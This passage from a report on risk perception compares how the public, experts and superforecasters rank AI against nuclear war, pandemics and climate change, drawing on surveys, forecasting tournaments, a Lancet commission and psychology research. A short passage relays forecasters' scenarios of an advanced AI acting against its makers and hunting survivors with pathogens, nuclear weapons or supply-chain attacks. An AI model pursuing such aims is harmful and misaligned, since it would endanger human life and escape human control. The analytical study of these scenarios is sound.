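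It isn't clear which answer is closer to what people believe. A percentage scale may push people towards whole numbers, and even 1% is a large probability for the end of humanity. Karger thinks many people who write down a small percentage do not distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

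The reference events could equally have pushed people's estimates too low. When the institute removed the least likely events in a follow-up test, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very low, not that it had those particular odds. The original experiment also changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

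The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. If so, any survey question about extinction may inflate the probabilities people give.

The question format may affect the order of the threats less than it affects the numbers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, though both medians were more than half a million times lower in the second. The comparison is rough, because medians for separate questions need not add up. But it suggests that people can have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers without having a stable probability for any of them.

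### The case for open questions

For this reason, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, relies on an open question. It asks people to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI, but doesn't accept "technology" as an answer.

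The Observatory wants to know how many people connect AI with human extinction without prompting. It has also asked for probabilities, but found that many people gave a number](https://), sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an extinction risk. An open question doesn't give these people an AI item to react to.

Its surveys of about 300 people in the United States show a steep rise in the share naming AI.

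| Date | Share naming AI among three causes |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With samples this small, the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance. The ten-point increase in 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce, and the rise since 2022 is far too large to be sampling error.

Critics object to the word "aware". A person may know the arguments about AI well but consider three other threats more likely, and the Observatory would count that person as unaware. The Observatory accepts the point but doubts that it affects many people, because it thinks few have three other extinction threats in mind. Elsey and Moss's results cast some doubt on that assumption, since most of their respondents easily named three.

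Another objection is that a place in the top three doesn't show how large people think the risk is. One person may think extinction is almost impossible and list AI as the least implausible cause, while another who lists it may expect disaster within a decade.

The samples are also a weakness. The Observatory recruits through Prolific. A reader of Georgiadis's *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication to the American and Dutch public*, an earlier Observatory study, warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public, and recommended reweighting the answers to correct for this. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend. But if Prolific's users have taken up AI faster than other Americans, the bias would exaggerate the trend too. The Observatory calls the method rough, reports that some participants do not take the questions seriously,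 and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

The American results differ from the British ones. In the Observatory's December 2025 survey, 24% of respondents named AI in answer to an open question, while 16% chose it from a closed list in YouGov's American poll that August. Much of the gap may come from the number of answers, since the Observatory asked for three and YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. AI made up roughly 8% of all answers in both. Americans may have needed less prompting to think of AI by 2025 than the British did in 2024, or the Observatory's unusual sample may have made up for the lack of a list. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to randomly assign the two formats to people from the same sample.

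### Ranking threats on more than danger

None of these formats measures where people think effort would do the most good. In *Existential Risks*, Gaskell tried to measure this in June 2022 by asking 150 people on Prolific to rank 11 risks separately by importance, tractability (how easily people could control the risk), neglectedness (how little attention and effort it receives) and worry.

"Unaligned artificial intelligence" ranked tenth for both importance and worry, ahead of only stellar explosions. The two rankings were very similar, with climate change and nuclear war at the top of both. The study predates ChatGPT and its participants were mostly Europeans in their twenties, so AI's position is mainly of historical interest.

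The results for tractability and neglectedness are more useful because they show a limit of the method. If people ranked 11 risks at random, each risk's average position would be about 6. For tractability, all 11 averages fell between 5.4 and 6.5, so participants barely agreed on which risks people could control. The averages for neglectedness were similar, except that climate change ranked as clearly the most neglected, at 4.7. Participants may have taken "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more attention, without comparing how much each one already gets. Few members of the public know enough about budgets and research programmes to make that comparison.

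### What each format can measure

| Format | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating threats one at a time | How many people have some concern about each threat | Which threat they would put first, or how often they think about it |
| Choosing one threat from a list | First choices | Support for threats that many people would put second |
| Choosing up to three from a list | Which threats people find most plausible once reminded of them | Concern about threats not on the list |
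| Naming threats unprompted | Salience | Belief in threats that people accept only when someone mentions them |
| Stating a probability | Possibly the order of threats, if the format is the same for each | The size of the risk that people believe in |
| Putting a full list in order | The relative position of every threat | The distance between positions, or whether people take any of the threats seriously |

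## How do experts and forecasters rank the same risks?

In 2022, superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause of a global catastrophe this century and AI the most likely cause of human extinction. AI specialists thought AI was several times more dangerous than the superforecasters did. In 2026, a panel of experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, but only on the assumption that AI advances very quickly. Other experts have ranked AI from 30th to the top tier, largely because they were judging different things.

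### The 2022 tournament

The older figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they wrote down forecasts and their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised the forecasts. The medians below come from the final stage.

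Accurate forecasts of human extinction are hard to reward because no one would be alive to receive a prize. For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which gave participants higher scores the more closely they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. Participants could also win prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who score well on this measure also make accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether their forecasts for 2100 are also accurate.

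In the table, "experts" means specialists in the threat concerned.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
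| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear extinction, experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by pathogens at 1.8%, just below AI, and the chance of one caused by asteroids or other non-human causes at 0.05%. The tournament's published medians do not include climate change as a cause of catastrophe, so they don't show where these forecasters would rank it.

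The figure for pathogens is less solid than the others. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the institute asked about them in a separate survey, without the debate and revision. The 1.8% is also a sum of two medians, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Still, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both experts and superforecasters considered biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

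The experts' figures of 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons come from 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists respectively, so they aren't one group's ranking of the two risks. People may choose to study a danger because they already think it is large, which would inflate specialists' estimates. This doesn't seem to have happened with the nuclear figure, because the Forecasting Research Institute also got a median of 8% from 45 experts in other fields.

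The choice of experts could matter more for AI. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement has long been concerned about AI. One superforecaster quoted in *The Extinction Tournament* did not notice any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

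Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters is therefore a general difference in pessimism, which need not change how each group ranks the threats. The two groups' estimates of catastrophe differed by almost a factor of six for AI and a factor of two for nuclear weapons. For extinction, the experts' medians were seven or eight times higher for both AI and nuclear weapons, and both groups considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity.

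Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views for a longer exchange. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical experts and forecasters.

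### Why AI overtakes nuclear weapons

Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to kill almost everyone. For superforecasters, the result is 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and less than 1% for pathogens. For the specialists, it is 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons. AI overtakes nuclear weapons in the extinction forecasts because forecasters think an AI catastrophe is much more likely to kill almost everyone.

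Their written arguments help explain this. Many forecasters thought that killing even 10% of humanity with nuclear weapons would take either a very large number of attacks on population centres or enough smoke to cause a severe nuclear winter. Extinction would be harder still, because a war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and people on isolated Pacific islands or in the Arctic would be unlikely targets. But forecasters disagreed sharply about nuclear winter. Some expected a catastrophic one after a limited war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one.

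*The Extinction Tournament* suggests that an advanced AI system, by contrast, might pursue the survivors. Forecasters who took the danger seriously imagined AI using engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. The sceptics replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places.

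The ranking also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. Nuclear arsenals already exist, whereas most of the AI risk in these forecasts comes from systems that nobody had built in 2022.

The institute also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, and separately the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share each time. But when asked to divide an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk in total but was getting too little at the time.

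### Forecasts from 2026

The tournament is now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Their estimates also depended on how powerful they expected AI to become. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

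Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the same approach on a larger scale. It asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, about two possible futures. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

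| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

If progress is rapid, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. To find AI's share, the institute divided each expert's forecast for AI by the same expert's forecast for all causes, then took the median of the results, which was about two-thirds. Dividing the median AI forecast of 10% by 15% gives the same answer here, but the results of the two methods can differ.

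The two-thirds figure applies only if AI progresses rapidly. An overall estimate would have to weight each scenario by its probability. Suppose rapid progress had a one-in-four chance and slow progress were the only alternative. An expert who held the median view in both cases would then put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4% (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%).

The one-in-four chance in that example is invented, and the panel has not given a usable figure to replace it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. The figure predicts panellists' opinions rather than the chance that the scenario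 will happen, and someone could be fairly sure that progress will be rapid and still expect most panellists to choose a different scenario.

Faster progress seems to increase AI's share of the risk by making AI more dangerous, without making the other threats much less dangerous. A rough calculation from the medians puts the risk from everything except AI at about five percentage points in both scenarios. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any event killed a tenth of humanity.

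The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and other threats as large dangers even without AI.

The risk from engineered pathogens can be hard to separate from the risk from AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A ranking could count the extra 1.2 percentage points under either AI or pathogens. A catastrophe by the institute's definition would also kill about 8,000 times as many people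 as this epidemic.

The risk of political breakdown also overlaps with the risk from AI. The 2026 panel's median expert expected no change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040, but saw a roughly 25% chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who predicted larger increases thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

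### A medical commission's list of 17 threats

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a comparison of threats that included AI, nuclear war, obesity and smoking. It measured most threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

The commission compared a plausible best case with a plausible worst case for each threat between 2025 and 2100. The difference is the health loss that policy could still prevent, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. A threat could therefore cause enormous harm and still score low if governments could do little about it.

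*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that 15 of the 17 threats each accounted for more than a billion avoidable disability-adjusted life years, or about twice the toll of COVID-19. Obesity, defined to include poor diet and inactivity, ranked first with 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. Climate change, conventional war and natural pandemics were also among the 15.

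The commission placed the other two threats in a separate top tier for "extinction potential", without ranking one above the other. These were nuclear war leading to famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons.

The top tier is short partly because the commission excluded threats that were very unlikely this century or too hard to quantify. It accepted that an asteroid or a supervolcano could in theory end humanity, but considered both too improbable before 2100. It left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to estimate the danger.

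Extinction by AI has no historical record to model, so the commission used forecasts. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's figures, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. The commission therefore provides no independent evidence that AI belongs at the top. Its category is also narrower than the tournament's question, which covered extinction from AI in general, including systems acting against their makers' wishes.

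AI would probably not lead the list if the commission had ranked everything by expected health loss. A 0.4% chance of killing 8 billion people means 32 million expected deaths. If each death cost 40 years of healthy life, the expected loss would be about 1.3 billion DALYs. That would make AI one of the major threats, but it is only a small fraction of the figure for obesity. Even the specialists' 3% would give 9.6 billion, less than half the obesity figure. The comparison is rough, because the commission's scores measure avoidable loss and this calculation ignores future generations. But it suggests that AI is in the top tier more because its worst outcome is so severe than because of its expected toll.

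### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum surveyed a much broader group for its 2026 report. In August and September 2025, respondents rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

As the first section noted, AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The World Economic Forum says the short-term rank may be low because respondents see the dangers of AI as distant, or because they count them under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The second explanation is plausible because "misinformation and disinformation" ranked second over two years. Someone who fears AI-generated propaganda could have given that item a high score and AI a low one.

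The time horizon alone cannot explain the result, because AI ranked eighth over an even shorter period, when the World Economic Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI, but it ranked that high because votes were spread over 33 risks. The Forum counted votes for this list, whereas it averaged everyone's ratings for the two-year list. A small group that is very worried about AI can lift it into the top ten in a vote without raising its average score much. The 2026 question also asked about likelihood, while the two-year question asked about severity.

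The Forum's respondents ranked extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth's natural systems as the three most severe risks over the next ten years. They placed AI above war between states and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, neither of which made the top ten. The superforecasters of 2022 had put nuclear weapons ahead of AI as a cause of catastrophe, but the Forum's definition of severity is much broader. It covers effects on people, the economy and natural resources, so a risk can rank highly without threatening to kill a tenth of humanity.

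### MIT's lower threshold for catastrophe

The highest recent probabilities for AI come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions each round and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

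In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought 18 of these had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. They expected the most severe harms from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance each of becoming catastrophic.

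These figures look far more alarming than those from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even if progress is rapid. But the MIT researchers counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, a threshold about 800 times lower than the institute's. They also counted financial losses above $100 billion and harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could therefore count as a catastrophe in the MIT study even if it killed no one.

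We can't reliably convert one scale into the other because we don't know how much of each 10% came from deaths or how likely an event that kills a million people is to kill 800 million. Also, the MIT figures are means, while the institute published medians.

The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The real combined figure should be lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system with dangerous capabilities might cause harm by helping someone build a weapon. The experts rated only AI risks, so the study can help set priorities within AI policy but cannot be used to rank AI against nuclear war or pandemics.

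### The same questions for experts and the public

Most comparisons between experts and the public rely on separate surveys with different wording. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking roughly 480 members of the public some of the nuclear weapons questions from its tournament. These people did not take part in the tournament's discussions.

| Event | Public | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
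|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 7% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2030 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The public gave the highest median estimate each time. Its estimate was less than twice the superforecasters' for a weapon that kills more than 1,000 people by 2030, but 1,000 times higher for extinction by the same date. Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths, so their 4.5% estimate means little.

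The public's estimates did not fall much as the events became more extreme. Taken literally, its medians imply that more than half of nuclear attacks that kill over 1,000 people would grow into a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in eight would. The public may believe escalation is that likely, but the percentage format may also have inflated its estimates for the rarest events.

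Experts and forecasters can also think an AI disaster more likely than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were the least worried group in the tournament but gave the highest estimate for this smaller disaster, so their low estimates for extinction do not mean that they consider AI safe.

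By the experts' standards, the public may appear to overrate nuclear weapons and underrate AI only because people tend to give middling answers to every question. The nuclear questions concerned unlikely events, and the AI question concerned one that experts think will probably happen. Middling answers would be higher than the experts' for the unlikely events and lower for the likely one, whatever the threat. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask both groups about AI and nuclear events of the same size.

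Public and expert estimates are most comparable on extinction. The institute's public surveys produced a median of 2% by 2100 for both AI and nuclear weapons, while experts and superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity, so the public may see less difference between the two threats. However, the comparison depends heavily on the question format. The public's 2% for AI is about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the same people's answer in the odds format, 1 in 30 million, is far below the superforecasters' figure.

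## Do vivid events explain the order?

Vivid events explain some of the changes in how people rank catastrophic risks, but not the whole order. The war in Ukraine probably made more Britons expect nuclear war to end humanity, but COVID-19 barely changed the share who expected a pandemic to do so. AI ranks fairly high even though it has never caused a catastrophe.

### The availability heuristic

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when something else, such as heavy news coverage, makes examples easy to recall.

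In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is easier to think of words that begin with a given letter than words that have it third, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters.

People can't judge the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to imagine a story that leads to it. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes to mind, and almost impossible if none does. They wrote that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while, but they offered this as an everyday observation and did not test it.

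The heuristic could therefore lower AI's rank, because people have no AI catastrophe to remember, or raise it, because they can easily imagine one.

### Causes of death and the news

The best-known evidence on availability and risk comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they told 40 people that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. On average, people thought accidents of all kinds killed about as many Americans as all diseases did, when disease killed 15 times as many.

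The researchers also counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days. Murder was less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes, partly because of news coverage. Warning people about this bias did not improve their answers.

People also overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. The public's middling forecasts for nuclear war and AI fit this pattern and may have little to do with news about either threat.

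Later research casts doubt on the link with the news. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data together with two similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic risks in all three countries, but only the American participants' estimates were distorted in the same direction. Across the three studies, the data were about seven times more likely if people misjudged dramatic and undramatic risks to the same extent. The number of cases people knew of among their friends, family and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

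The later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and all three concerned ordinary causes of death. Nobody knows anyone who died in a nuclear winter or an AI takeover, so people may have to rely more on the media to judge those threats. Pachur also accepts that news coverage may affect how worried people are, even if it doesn't distort their estimates of how many people die. Still, heavy coverage of a threat doesn't by itself show that the coverage determines its rank.

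### What changed after COVID-19

If memorable events drive the rankings, a threat should rise after a disaster and fall back as memories fade. In 2016, YouGov asked Britons about the most likely causes of human extinction. It asked again in early 2022, two years into the pandemic and just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The table also includes the 2023 British poll that Elsey and Moss used for comparison.

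| Threat | Likely cause of extinction, 2016 | Early 2022 | 2023 | Government should plan for it, 2016 | Early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 76% | 79% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 75% | 81% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 84% |
| Robots or AI | – | – | 17% | 27% | 43% |

The share choosing a pandemic rose by only three points between 2016 and 2022, which is within the margin of error. The share choosing climate change rose by 11 points over the same period, without any single event comparable to COVID-19. These results count against the simplest version of the availability explanation.

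But support for government planning against pandemics rose by 11 points, and pandemics moved from third place to first among the four threats in the table. COVID-19 was a vivid example of a pandemic, but one that humanity survived. People could reasonably want governments to prepare for the next one without thinking it more likely to kill everybody.

The effect is much larger in questions about current threats. Concern about pandemics fell sharply in both the Munich and Ipsos surveys after the worst of COVID-19, as availability predicts when memories fade. This doesn't show that people were biased, because an epidemic was a greater immediate threat in 2020 than in 2025.

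### What changed after the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The British figures for nuclear war fit the availability explanation better. The share choosing it rose by five points in the five and a half years to early 2022, then by 12 points between early 2022 and 2023, a period that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The question may not have been identical each time, but the share choosing pandemics stayed level and the share choosing climate change fell, so a general change in how people answered is unlikely to explain the rise.

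The effect may not last, or may be weaker elsewhere. More than three years after the invasion, nuclear weapons ranked no higher in the Munich index for the G7 than they had before it. Although the war in Ukraine was still going on, the share of Americans who feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons fell from 55.8% in 2024 to 53.7% in 2025, according to Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)*. The shares who feared that North Korea or Iran would use them each fell by four or five points.

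The conflict with Iran is another test. Fear of the United States entering another world war barely changed between 2024 and 2025, then rose by 2.7 points in the April 2026 survey, which could be due to chance. It moved from sixth place to second partly because several other fears fell. If those fears had kept their 2025 scores, world war would have ranked fourth.

However, world war was the only older fear in the 2026 top ten that rose, while the others fell by an average of more than five points. Its gain of about eight points relative to the rest is harder to dismiss if people were reporting less fear of everything that year.

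Fear that Iran would use nuclear weapons, the fear most directly connected to the conflict, did not rise. People may have worried more about a wider war than about an Iranian bomb, or some may have concluded from the conflict that Iran was less able to build one.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same events. In a YouGov poll of 1,148 Americans in October 2025, 46% thought the country was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, including 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans (Yeni Şafak, *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade*, 2025). Both groups had lived through the same wars, so much of the gap probably comes from how much they trusted the Trump administration to handle them.

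### Dread and unfamiliarity

AI's position is harder to explain with events. British support for planning against robots or AI rose by 16 points between 2016 and early 2022, the largest rise for any threat YouGov asked about. By then, no AI disaster had happened and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

Psychologists who study perceived risk have another explanation, which does not require a past disaster. They ask people to rate many hazards on several scales, then look for scales whose ratings correlate. In classic studies, two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that policies may fail if regulators don't understand these judgments.

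The first dimension is dread. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* lists its main components: a hazard scores high if people fear it, cannot control it, do not choose to face it and think it could kill many people at once. The second dimension is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are unknown, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

A loss of control over AI would seem to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear war is also very dreadful but much more familiar, and an engineered pathogen would be dreadful and invisible. These placements are informed guesses, and testing them would require people's ratings of all three hazards on the same scales.

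One large set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, does include AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced the norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including nuclear energy, on nine of the traditional scales. The researchers collected the ratings to test computer models that predict perceived risk from language, not to rank threats to humanity. The item "artificial intelligence" is also much broader than an AI catastrophe, and nuclear energy is very different from nuclear war.

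Dread could help explain why AI ranked higher for concern than for likelihood in YouGov's 2023 poll, since people can dread something without expecting it. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people in earlier research dreaded but thought fairly unlikely.

Saying that people fear AI because they dread it explains little, since dread partly means how much people fear a hazard. A more informative finding would be that people who think nobody could control an advanced AI fear it more than people who think its makers could.

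The two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, may also fit some threats better than others. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them did not always group into these dimensions. In *Credible Threat*, which compared coronavirus with climate change, the dimensions appeared clearly only when the researchers used a few core questions for each. People who thought the effects of climate change were further away felt less informed about it, but people who thought the effects of coronavirus were further away felt more informed about it.

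Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain fear of AI well. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 25.9% of Americans feared "technology that I don't understand", about half the share who feared AI replacing people at work. Many of those worried about work seem to fear something specific that AI might do.

### Why AI users are less afraid

If unfamiliarity adds to fear, people who use AI often should fear it less. Chapman's 2026 survey appears to support this. Karapaia reports that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

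The gap does not show that using AI makes people less afraid, because people who already fear AI may avoid it. Chapman's researchers say they cannot tell whether use reduced the fear. On Marketplace, the correspondent David Brancaccio suggested that technology enthusiasts may be optimists to begin with.

Usefulness could also matter more than familiarity. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a tendency to see useful technologies as safer across several fields, including gene technology and nuclear energy. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot may see it as less dangerous without understanding it any better. Age, education and politics might affect both how much people use AI and how much they fear it.

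Seth Benzell, an economist quoted by Karapaia, thinks fear of AI may decline because the number of users is growing quickly. But concern about AI in Pew's surveys was about the same in 2026 as in 2025. YouGov's 2023 finding is also evidence against his prediction, since frequent users were more concerned about AI than people who never used it. However, that poll asked about the end of the human race, while Chapman's question was about politics.

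A better test would give AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and measure everyone's fears at the start and again after several months. Even then, the result might apply only to the kind of AI the participants had used, because a person can learn that a chatbot is harmless and helpful without learning anything about how a much more powerful system would behave.

### When fear feeds on itself

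Public concern can also grow without a new event, because people react to each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how alarm might spread this way. When some people express alarm about a danger, others think of it more easily. Some of them become alarmed too, which draws still more attention to the danger.

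Kuran and Sunstein gave two reasons why people join a cascade. Some have little information of their own and assume that so many worried people must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies or politicians can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a danger that suits their cause.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a general framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and have large effects on society and the economy.

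The debate over recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, shows that this can happen before anyone is hurt. In the 1970s, scientists who warned of possible dangers at first won praise for acting responsibly. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, a growing share of Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction. This could be a cascade, but AI also improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, and people who noticed would have had good reason to change their minds independently. The percentage would rise in either case, so we can't tell from the rise alone which explanation is right.

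Pew's results are harder to reconcile with a continuing cascade. Concern about AI in daily life jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since, whereas a cascade should keep growing until it has persuaded most of the people it can. The cascade may already have done that, or unprompted mentions may have grown because people are more aware of AI, without being much more worried about it.

Social pressure can also keep people from admitting a fear, as Elsey and Moss suggested it may have done in Britain. If so, part of the recent rise could come from people who had been worried for years and now feel able to say so.

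### Whether one fear displaces another

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so growing concern about one threat reduces concern about others. If that is right, AI could rise in the rankings by displacing older fears, and COVID-19 should have reduced concern about climate change.

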